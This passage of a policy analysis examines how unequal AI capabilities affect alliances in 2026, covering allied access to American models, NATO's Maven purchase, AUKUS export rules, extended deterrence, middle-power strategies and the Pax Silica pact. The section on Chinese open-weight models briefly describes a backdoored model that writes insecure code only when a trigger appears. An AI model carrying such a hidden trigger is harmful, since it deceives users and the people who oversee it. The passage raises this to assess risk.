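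Britain's experience suggests how much discretion this leaves Washington. At some point the administration asked American developers not to give the AI Security Institute new models before release, even though the institute had helped to test Fable. It dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain is one of America's closest allies and has one of the most experienced government teams for testing AI, yet its early access depended on a request that Washington could make or withdraw without changing any law.

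Reiners wants the United States to guarantee its allies access to American AI. A complete guarantee would be hard to believe, because a government that thought a model was dangerous would probably cut off access anyway. A promise of several months' notice before any non-emergency cutoff would be easier to keep. Like a stockpile, it would also give allies time to move to another model. For emergencies, Washington could agree in advance that named allied cyberdefenders would keep their access on the same terms as American ones. Neither promise would cover the case that worries allies most, a serious quarrel with the United States.

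## Military commitments between allies with unequal AI

Unequal AI can strain a defence alliance even if the leading country never cuts off its allies' access to the technology. Forces that plan and choose targets at very different speeds fight less well together. The leading country may also want different things from its allies, and its promise to defend them may become easier or harder to believe.

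### Fighting at different speeds

Unequal AI can make allied forces less interoperable, meaning that their units and equipment are less able to work together. Suppose two allies must both approve a strike on a missile launcher that will move in 20 minutes. If AI lets one ally analyse the images and decide in 5 minutes, but the other takes 40, the launcher will move before both have approved the strike. The faster ally could strike alone, or it could press the slower one to approve targets it has not checked, in which case both would share the blame for mistakes such as the school strike in Minab.

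Allied systems may also be unable to share the data that AI needs. ECFR's *NATO’s digital arsenal* gives the example of Link 16, a NATO data network that dates from when computers were much weaker. Each radar must turn its raw echoes into confirmed targets before sharing them, and it discards any echo it cannot identify.

Suppose an echo is equally likely to come from a drone or a bird, and each of three radars gets a reading that is three times as likely from a drone as from a bird. Based on one reading, the probability of a drone is 75 percent, so a radar that reports only targets with a probability of at least 90 percent would not report the echo. Pooling the three readings, if they are independent, raises the probability to 96 percent (27/28), which is enough to report a drone that each radar alone would have discarded.

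AI can also give allies new reasons to disagree. Major General Paul Lynch, who directs NATO's intelligence policy, described a commander who receives contradictory reports from two countries' AI models, each trained on its own country's images and labels. Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026) reports that Lynch wants common rules for documenting models and stating the confidence level of their results. The United States already uses AI to analyse satellite images, while some of NATO's 32 members are only starting to consider basic questions about it.

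### NATO's purchase of Maven

NATO's main response has been to buy the American system. It acquired a version of Palantir's Maven for its operational command on 25 March 2025, only six months after setting out its requirements, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). NATO awarded the contract without competition. Maven was already in use across nine NATO countries, according to Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that the system became fully operational on 22 June 2026. The system is also cleared to run on NATO's classified network.

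On that date, the US government's order against Anthropic's best models was still in force. NATO's Maven is less exposed to such an order because it can use models from several developers, including Mistral in France and Meta in the United States. Palantir denies that anyone could switch the system off from the United States, according to InternetUA's *Європа шукає альтернативи американському військовому софту Palantir* (2026).

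Washington can restrict what allies do with American software without switching it off. Britain and France gave Ukraine European-made Storm Shadow cruise missiles, but according to ECFR, Ukraine could not at first fire them at targets inside Russia because the mission-planning software and data came under American arms rules.

European governments have drawn different conclusions. Adamowski (2026) reported on 30 November in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* that Poland had signed a contract for Maven. *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the contract's value at $300 million. Britain has a three-year, £240 million contract for Palantir software that works with NATO's, according to *Why are European governments reevaluating their agreements* (Desmarais, 2026).

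Germany has left Palantir off its shortlist. A person familiar with the plans told Reuters that the remaining candidates were less capable than Palantir but could meet about 80 percent of Germany's needs within a year. According to the Reuters story, published in the Jerusalem Post as *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, France wants its own system, Arcadia, ready for field use by mid-2027. The Netherlands wants a European alternative within two years.

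Several national systems could leave Europe as fragmented as before, while a single European system might only change which country the others depend on. German officials worry about this with Arcadia because all its suppliers are French, according to The Next Web's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*. ECFR proposes shared software whose code every participating government could inspect, with a multinational body to certify and distribute it. No single state would control the software, but it would take time to build. NATO's Admiral Pierre Vandier said Palantir had "no real competitor" able to deliver fast enough, according to The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO Says*.

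### AUKUS and the limits of a licence exemption

Australia, Britain and the United States announced the AUKUS pact in September 2021. Its first part will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. The second, Pillar II, covers other advanced technologies, including AI and autonomy, as Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces first Pillar II signature project* explains.

American arms rules, known as ITAR, normally require a licence to send military technology abroad. Since September 2024, approved organisations in the US, UK and Australia have been able to exchange many items without one. The final version of this exemption took effect on 30 December 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *US, UK, Australia Simplify Defense Item Trade Exemptions*. The exemption does not cover items on an Excluded Technology List.

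Companies seem to have been slow to use the exemption. In August 2026 the Australian Department of Defence urged them, in *Utilising licence free environment to support projects under AUKUS*, to rely on it "rather than defaulting to licence applications". ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026) credits Pillar II with useful mechanisms for cooperation and experiments, but argues that the real test will be whether it delivers.

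The exemption also did not protect Britain and Australia in June, because it covers the State Department's arms rules and the order against Anthropic came from the Commerce Department under separate rules. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* describes a similar gap in older defence trade treaties, which cover fewer items than they once did because Commerce now controls some of those items. An alliance agreement on AI would have to bind both departments to be much use.

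### Access to cyber-capable models at Ankara

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026, a week after the June controls ended. They announced in *The Ankara Summit Declaration* that they were developing a "transatlantic warfighting cloud" and "adopting powerful AI models". The declaration does not address which allies may use the models best at finding and exploiting software flaws.

At first only a few countries, including Britain, had permission to evaluate Anthropic's Mythos, and Stanciuc reports that other European allies were clamouring for access. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies could use every capability their adversaries could if they moved first, but that depends on having access. Anthropic planned to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, though Axios noted that the US Commerce Department could still withdraw access.

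European governments may have avoided the subject because they had more urgent quarrels with Washington over Greenland, Iran and military spending. ICDS's *NATO After Ankara* (2026) says that avoiding a public argument with the United States was one of their main, unspoken aims. In the Atlantic Council's *Eleven takeaways from the NATO Summit in Ankara* (2026), LeAnne Howard, a former White House adviser on NATO, expects agreement on the cloud and the AI models to be harder to reach than the $50 billion of defence deals announced at the summit.

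A shared cloud would give the United States its own reason to help allies get models good enough to find flaws in their networks before attackers do. If an attacker could enter the cloud through a flaw in one member's network, American data would be at risk too.

### What the leader needs from its allies

Burden-sharing among allies has traditionally meant contributing troops, money and territory. If AI and autonomous weapons do more of the fighting, a leading state may need fewer foreign soldiers and more of the inputs that AI requires. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026) lists chip fabrication, high-bandwidth memory, open-source models and critical minerals as areas where the United States is weak and allies could help.

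An ally's bargaining power depends largely on how hard its contribution is to replace. A large American lead in AI would probably affect different partners as follows:

| Main contribution | Examples | Likely bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, memory and chipmaking machines | Taiwan (which has no defence treaty with the US), South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | Higher, until the US can make its own |
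| Energy and sites for data centres | United Arab Emirates, Norway | Somewhat higher, though many countries can offer these |
| Bases and airspace | Japan, Spain, Turkey | Little changed, because location is hard to replace |
| Battlefield data and experience with drones | Ukraine | Higher while the experience is recent |
| Infantry and other general-purpose forces | Many smaller European allies | Lower, unless the US runs short of troops |

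Even an ally that contributes something scarce may get little in return. The European Union can bargain with ASML's chipmaking machines, yet it joined Pax Silica without a guarantee of access to American models. Withholding the machines would take effect slowly, because existing chip factories would keep running, and it would also hurt ASML.

American policy in 2026 fits the argument only in part. According to Axios, the White House increasingly values partners for how they can help it win the AI race. PBS's *What to know about NATO's summit in Turkey* reports that a Pentagon review of US forces in Europe is considering whether the United States has full use of bases and airspace there. But the review follows a dispute over the Iran war, in which Spain refused to let American aircraft use its bases, so AI is not the obvious cause. Washington still wants its allies to have larger conventional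 forces, and NATO's European members and Canada raised their core defence spending by more than $139 billion in 2025. A country that leads in AI but uses up its missiles as fast as the United States did in Iran will still want allied factories.

### Would an AI leader fight for its allies?

Extended deterrence is a promise to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary, to discourage others from attacking it. The promise has always been hard to believe, because keeping it could expose the protector's own cities to nuclear attack. Charles de Gaulle asked John F. Kennedy in 1961 whether the United States would trade New York for Paris.

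AI might make the American promise to defend allies more credible by reducing the harm the United States would suffer in keeping it. Autonomous weapons could reduce American casualties, and better missile defences could reduce the damage to American cities. AI might also make the promise less credible, because a country that could protect itself alone would lose less if an ally fell. During the Cold War, the United States defended Western Europe and Japan partly to keep their industry out of Soviet hands. That industry would matter less to the United States if its own economy had grown far larger than everyone else's.

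These effects can offset each other. Suppose the loss of an ally would cost the United States 9, and defending it would cost 12, of which 4 is the cost of conventional fighting and 8 is the risk of nuclear attack. An enemy would have reason to doubt the American promise. The results change with what AI does:

| Effect of AI | Cost of losing the ally | Cost of defending it | Is defence worthwhile? |
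|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 4 + 8 = 12 | No |
| Halves the cost of conventional fighting | 9 | 2 + 8 = 10 | No |
| Halves the nuclear risk | 9 | 4 + 4 = 8 | Yes |
| Halves the nuclear risk and makes the ally less important | 7 | 4 + 4 = 8 | No |

If Russia and China keep their ability to retaliate, as seems likely unless AI advances very suddenly, an American lead in AI would mostly reduce American losses in conventional fighting, which are a smaller danger than nuclear retaliation. American promises to defend allies against either country would therefore become little more credible. North Korea's arsenal is much smaller, so AI might reduce the nuclear risk to the United States considerably. But defences that protected Los Angeles would not protect Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. South Koreans might find the American promise more credible but also have more reason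 to fear that Washington would start a war that would mostly harm them.

The closest precedent for a leading power that hardly needs its allies is the United States after the Soviet collapse. It kept its alliances, and NATO took in ten new members between 1999 and 2004. This is evidence against the idea that a secure leader will abandon its allies, but Russia was weak at the time, so promising to defend them seemed to carry little risk. A country that led in AI would also not treat all allies alike. It would have a stronger reason to defend South Korea, which has memory-chip factories, than an ally that made nothing it needed.

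### Allied interest in nuclear weapons

Allies that doubt America's promise to defend them may look for other nuclear protection. Emmanuel Macron offered in March 2025 to discuss extending France's deterrent to European partners, and Britain and France agreed that July to coordinate their nuclear forces. In South Korea, majorities have told pollsters for more than a decade that they want the country to have its own nuclear weapons. The subject is more sensitive in Japan, whose government has promised since 1967 not to possess or make nuclear weapons or allow them into the country.

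AI explains very little of this. South Korean support grew with North Korea's nuclear tests and long-range missiles, years before anyone worried about access to frontier models. In Europe, the main causes are Russia's invasion of Ukraine and doubts about Donald Trump. In June 2026 the Pentagon cut the troops, warships, aircraft and drones it would send if a NATO member came under attack, according to Fortune (2026). Trump has also threatened to annex Greenland, which belongs to an ally. The AI cutoff in June gave allies another, comparatively minor reason for doubt.

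A growing American lead in AI could matter more in future if allies concluded that Washington no longer needed them. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, reckoned that a 5 percent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that reassuring the Europeans required a 95 percent chance. Allies might therefore seek their own weapons even while the American promise still deterred their enemies.

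AI could also make a new nuclear arsenal less useful by helping a rival find and destroy it. The arsenal would be small at first, and small arsenals are the easiest to eliminate. This would be a bigger problem for Japan, whose main rival has AI only months behind the best, than for South Korea if it wanted weapons only against North Korea.

### China's looser ties

The United States has promised to defend the other 31 members of NATO, as well as Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines, among others. China has only one mutual defence treaty, signed with North Korea in 1961. Its 2001 friendship treaty with Russia requires the two countries to consult if either faces a threat, but not to fight for each other. Russia and North Korea signed a mutual defence treaty in 2024.

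China has fewer of the problems that unequal AI causes in an alliance than the United States does. It has no counterpart to NATO's integrated command, so it has less need to make its systems work with other countries'. Russia has a larger nuclear arsenal than China and does not rely on Chinese protection, so a Chinese lead in AI would not make Russia wonder whether China would still defend it. But China cannot count on Russian forces in a war over Taiwan, or combine its strength with a partner's as closely as the United States can.

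Some AI cooperation between China and Russia is public. At the end of 2024, Vladimir Putin ordered the Russian government and Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that develops AI models, to work with China on AI research. Russia is also among the countries where DeepSeek has spread most. Scott and Pan note that China offers open-source technology to partners, mostly in developing countries, as an alternative to closed American systems.

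Russia can download an open-weight Chinese model and run it without China's permission, so it does not risk suddenly losing access to that model. But Ukraine can download the same files, so they give Russia no special advantage. Russia also needs chips to run the model, and China has few to spare while American export controls limit China's supply.

There is little public evidence that China gives Russia closed models or military AI. In exchange for such systems, Russia could offer data from the war in Ukraine, which would be valuable to a Chinese military that has not fought a major war recently. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, Russia would have to bargain for access to them, much as America's allies do now with American models.

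## What states without frontier AI can do

Most countries depend on AI from American or Chinese companies. Middle powers, such as Germany, Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates, are states with substantial economic or military power that cannot match the United States or China in AI. They have a lot to lose from this dependence, but they also have some ways to reduce it. How well these work depends largely on how fast AI advances.

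### The bleak case

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) argues that if AI advances quickly and no international agreement stops the most dangerous work, middle powers can do almost nothing on their own. The argument has five steps:

1. Access to the best AI will matter more to a country's fate than everything else combined.
2. Once AI has automated most AI research, the best AI will also improve fastest. The leader's advantage will then keep growing until it becomes a decisive strategic advantage.
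3. The superpowers will therefore put the full resources of the state into a race to superintelligence.
4. The race will end with one superpower dominating everyone, with humanity losing control of AI, or with a major war that the losing side starts while it still can.
5. Middle powers are too far behind to win the race, and none of them can make the superpowers stop it.

A middle power could still ally with one superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy the paper calls "Vassal's Wager". Suppose the patron has a 60 percent chance of winning, the winner has a 70 percent chance of keeping control of its AI, and there is an 80 percent chance of avoiding a major war. If these are independent, the wager has about a 34 percent chance of succeeding (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8). Even if it succeeded, the middle power could do nothing to stop the winner from later violating its sovereignty.

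A country would face the same risks of war and loss of control whether it took a side or stayed neutral, so its choice only affects how the winner treats it. If it has a 60% chance of picking the winner, and the winner's allies get a payoff of 1 while the loser's allies get 0, it does better to stay neutral whenever neutral countries get more than 0.6.

Each step can be challenged. The claim that the leader's advantage can only grow is the least certain, since Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones for three years. Rendall and colleagues add that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for states to adapt. The first step also leaves out nuclear weapons. Britain and France have them, and if their deterrents survive, even a country far ahead in AI could not simply dictate to them.

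It is also unclear whether both superpowers will run the race the paper expects. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* finds that neither has decided what winning would mean, and that military victory is only one of three competing ideas. The last step of the argument probably holds for any single middle power, but several together supply machines and components the leader needs.

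*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* describes a less bleak outcome, in which the United States outgrows everyone else but binds itself to respect their sovereignty. Citizens of middle powers could then be rich and free, although their countries would have little economic weight. For this to happen, the United States would have to find a way to make a promise it could not break, the same difficulty Patell and Guest encountered.

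According to the paper, the future would be much harder to predict if AI stopped improving before it could automate AI research. Middle powers could still lose influence if foreign companies automated large parts of their economies, but they would have years to act and four main choices.

### Aligning with the leader

A country that aligns with a leading AI power gets the best technology quickly without paying to develop it. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends alignment as one of four approaches. Its example is the United Arab Emirates, which got access to advanced models and a place in the American data-centre network in return for capital, energy and a useful location. Chatham House believes this makes the country a valued partner rather than a vassal.

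The main vehicle for alignment is Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain alliance. By ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), seven countries signed its Declaration in December 2025, and the number of signatories had reached 25 by August 2026. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* prints the full text. The signatories:

- encourage joint work on minerals, energy, chips, data centres and frontier models;
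- seek to use only networks and data centres that "countries or entities of concern" do not control;
- accept that they should coordinate how they protect sensitive technology, and intend to cooperate on screening foreign investment;
- will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology.

The last item is the closest the European Union came to receiving a promise of access when it joined in June. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, reports that the European Commission confirmed the Declaration is not legally binding. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) lists the expected benefits as stronger supply chains, better coordination and new business opportunities. A Commission official travelled to the United States to sign on 23 June (Adnkronos,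 *EU, 'Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today'*, 2026), when the American order against Anthropic's best models was still in force.

The EU joined Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact, despite objections from member states, with France among the loudest critics. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact* notes that only two weeks earlier, Brussels had announced a plan to depend less on foreign suppliers. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join* reports that the Commission won over doubtful governments with its own guarantees, not US ones, about their role in the initiative. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) objects that the European Parliament held no debate before the decision and that the Commission published no impact assessment.

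Washington has since asked its partners to extend cooperation to ports, energy systems and communications. On 15 November, nine countries joined the United States in signing the San Francisco Declaration, which does this: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (Maxwell, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, 2026). EU countries objected to vague definitions and feared for their freedom to regulate, Euronews reports in *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The financial return is also uncertain. The State Department announced a $250 million fund in March, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of it the government had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

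Aligning with a great power can harm local communities. The Philippine government agreed to host an industrial hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, which it estimates could use up to 90 million litres of water a day. More than 70 organisations oppose the project, partly because it could displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people.

Aligning with an AI leader fails if the leader no longer needs its partner or drags it into a conflict. The second has happened to some extent to the United Arab Emirates, which Iran attacked during this year's war with the United States and Israel. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, praising the country's courage.

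### Using Chinese open-weight models

A state that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever Washington or Beijing decides. These models cost almost nothing to obtain, and many of the best are Chinese. A country can use Chinese models while aligning with Washington. Singapore was a founding signatory of the US-led Pax Silica, yet in 2025 its national AI programme built a version of its regional language model on Alibaba's Qwen.

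Running a Chinese model on domestic computers avoids sending data to China, but other risks remain. A developer can train a model to behave normally until it meets a particular trigger. It might, for example, write insecure code only when a prompt mentions a certain ministry. The published files consist of billions of numbers, and nobody can yet inspect them well enough to rule this out. Chinese models also tend to follow Beijing's line on subjects such as Taiwan. Users can retrain the models to remove known biases, but retraining is of little help against a trigger they have not found.

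The supply of new models could end as well. If the best open-weight models are seven months behind the frontier and Chinese companies stop publishing, users will be nineteen months behind a year later. Open-weight models also need chips, and most good chips are American designs that the US government can control.

### Building at home

Domestic models and data centres would protect a country from both Washington and Beijing, if it could afford good ones. In Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), five American companies are on course to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it for AI. That is about $1.9 billion a day. The table converts the main European sums at the exchange rate Brookings uses, and adds the American fund for Pax Silica:

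| Programme | Size | Equivalent spending by the five companies |
|---|---|---|
| EU and national money for AI "gigafactories" (very large data centres) | Up to €10 billion | 6 days |
| The same with the hoped-for private investment | €30 billion | 18 days |
| InvestAI, the EU's overall target for public and private money | €200 billion | 4 months |
| Pax Silica Fund | $250 million | 3 hours |

The European money is also slow to arrive. The Commission announced InvestAI in February 2025 and invited bids for up to seven gigafactories in July 2026. EconoTimes expects the Commission to choose the winners in early 2027 (*EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica*, 2026).

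Chinese developers have shown that a small budget can still produce good models. South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, but the Korean models are still not as good as the best ones. Segal doubts that middle powers can catch up if frontier models keep requiring enormous amounts of money and power, and especially if AI starts to improve itself.

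AI systems that countries build themselves may not be very independent either. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Mistral, France's leading AI company, increasingly depends on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft's money and customers.

Free Chinese models further weaken the case for building a domestic model. One that is a year and a half behind the frontier is of little use if a better one is free. It is worth having mainly where a foreign model is unacceptable however good it is, as in power grids, hospitals and defence. Brookings recommends that middle powers concentrate on such uses, partly because they cannot beat China on price.

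### Combining with other middle powers

Several countries could share the cost of AI systems that none can afford alone. Suppose a secure AI system for hospitals costs $3 billion a year to develop and maintain, and each country's hospitals would pay $1 billion a year for it. No country would build it alone, but four together could cover the cost with $1 billion to spare. If two of them dropped out, the other two would lose $1 billion between them, so each country would hesitate until the others had committed. Brookings therefore proposes binding agreements under which governments buy from one another's suppliers.

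*Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) also favours small groups whose members have complementary strengths. Japan has robotics and precision engineering, South Korea has memory chips and competitive models, and Europe has money, researchers and a large market.

Actual cooperation is much more modest. In December 2025 the EU and Canada signed a memorandum on AI that covers adoption by industry, large-scale computing and research. The memorandum makes it easier for researchers and companies to work together, but it creates no shared frontier laboratory and no common budget large enough to fund one. Brookings estimates that a serious effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national programmes could provide tens of billions.

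Coalitions can fail because their members want different things. European governments still compete over who will host the computers and whose companies will benefit, and a new EU-wide borrowing programme would face legal challenges and vetoes. Washington might also object. Reuters reported in August on a draft State Department letter that would tell partners that signing Pax Silica is incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with it. It is not known whether the department sent the letter. The obvious target is a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a group of middle powers with no connection to China.

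The four choices protect against different events:

| Event | Align | Chinese open weights | Build | Combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington cuts off hosted models | Exposed | Models keep running | Models keep running, but may be weak | As for building, with better models |
| Washington stops chip sales | Exposed | Existing chips only | Existing chips only | Existing chips, plus any shared reserves |
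| Chinese companies stop publishing models | Little effect | Further behind every month | Little effect | Little effect |
| One superpower gains a decisive strategic advantage | Depends on its goodwill | No protection | No protection | No protection |

A country can cheaply guard against the first and third events by using American models while keeping a tested open-weight model ready. Chips are the harder problem because every option depends on them.

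### Bargaining power from the supply chain

The dependence on chips also runs the other way. The United States relies on ASML's lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, and on memory from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung. These positions give middle powers some influence, but the suppliers differ in how quickly they could do harm:

| Supplier | How soon a stoppage would hurt | Why its government might not order one | What would erode its position |
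|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Slowly for new machines, sooner if it stopped servicing old ones | American rules reach some foreign equipment, and ASML would lose sales | A rival machine, or chips that need less advanced ones |
| TSMC | Within months | Taiwan depends on American help against China | TSMC's own factories in Arizona, and competitors |
| SK Hynix and Samsung | Within months | South Korea depends on American protection | Expansion by the American company Micron |

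Cutting off a country's supply of new chips would make it lose ground quickly to rivals that still received them, because the world's compute is growing so fast. If the capacity added each quarter keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock will grow at about the same rate. After a year without new chips, the country would then have only 40 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had, and after two years only 16 percent.

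The suppliers that could do the United States the most immediate harm are in the places that most need its protection. Taiwan could hardly cut off the country it expects to help defend it from China. Threatening to withhold supplies would also give Washington a reason to pay for replacements, as chokepoints usually do. Brookings advises middle powers not to treat their control of key supplies as a weapon, and sees its value in giving both sides a reason for restraint.

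Disunity further weakens the leverage that middle powers get from supplying products that are hard to replace. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's lack of a common chip policy weakens its bargaining position, even though ASML is European. AI could eventually erode all such leverage by helping American engineers design substitutes. A middle power that wants a lasting guarantee of access to frontier AI should therefore negotiate before that happens.

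### When allies would balance against the leader

In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), the political scientist Stephen Walt argued that states form alliances against the greatest threat, which is not always the most powerful state. A state's threat depends on its overall power, its distance, its ability to attack and how aggressive its intentions seem. Threatened states usually balance against the threatening state, but they are more likely to "bandwagon", or join it, if they are weak, have no useful allies, or think they can appease it.

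Walt's theory helps to explain why Japan, South Korea and Australia have stayed close to the United States even though it leads in AI. China is weaker overall but much closer to them, and they worry more about its intentions. India has fought China over their shared border. China is less of a direct threat to most of Europe, while the June cutoff and American threats to annex Greenland have made American intentions look worse. On this theory, Europe should therefore be the more reluctant partner, and it has been.

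An American lead in AI could make other states less reassured by their distance from the United States. A cyberattack can cross an ocean as easily as a border, so a distant country with far better AI might seem almost as threatening as a nearby one. American intentions would then matter more to allies, who would treat each use of export controls against them as evidence of those intentions.

It is hard to tell from membership in Pax Silica whether a state is balancing against China or bandwagoning with the United States. Japan was balancing if it joined because it fears China, while Germany was closer to bandwagoning if it joined because it fears losing American technology. Since either motive could lead a state to join, the growing membership is not evidence that allies trust the United States.

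Balancing against a leader in AI also has a timing problem. Middle powers can do most to limit the leader while its advantage is small, but that is also when they have the least reason to see it as a threat. If the advantage became decisive, nearly all of them would see the threat, but resistance would be pointless. Walt's theory would then predict bandwagoning, or aligning with the leader, since weak states with no useful allies have few other options.

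### Two blocs, several or a looser order

In a real AI bloc, member countries share technology with one another, withhold it from outsiders and cannot belong to another bloc. The alliances of 2026 mostly lack these features.

Pax Silica's members have neither guaranteed access to American models nor a common list of technologies to withhold. *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, notes that the San Francisco Declaration sets out principles and working groups but creates no binding system of export restrictions on China. Together the signatories probably produce more than half of world output, the share Davidson thinks a bloc needs to outgrow everyone else, but their combined output matters only if they act as a bloc.

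States have so far been able to join both US-led and Chinese-led AI groups. Kazakhstan signed the US-led Pax Silica and also joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. Estonia chose to be only an observer in Pax Silica but signed a separate declaration on AI, according to the Estonian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes that declaration, which 35 countries signed, as favouring growth over strict regulation.

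The Gulf states lean most clearly towards Washington. In June, Bahrain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed a Pax Silica statement promising cooperation on chips and possible joint exports of AI technology, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The Emirati company G42 had already designed a system to prove that it meets Pax Silica's security requirements. But the Gulf states also sell energy to China and have strong reasons to continue.

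India's alignment is less clear. It was not part of Pax Silica at the start but signed the November declaration. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), some Indian commentators expected Pax Silica to be a club of chipmaking countries that could control supplies to everyone else, while Washington always presented it as being about AI. India also belongs to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia, and has long avoided alliances.

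These choices suggest a loose order with two centres, in which many countries buy American chips, use both American and Chinese models, and sign agreements with either side as long as they don't have to give up the other. Chatham House thinks the race may become multipolar if current trends continue. A third centre would need compute and models that neither superpower controls, and neither Europe nor any group of middle powers is close to having them. Two firm blocs could form sooner than a third centre. If Washington made exclusivity a condition of access to the best American models, or Beijing stopped its companies from publishing theirs, countries that now use both would have to choose.
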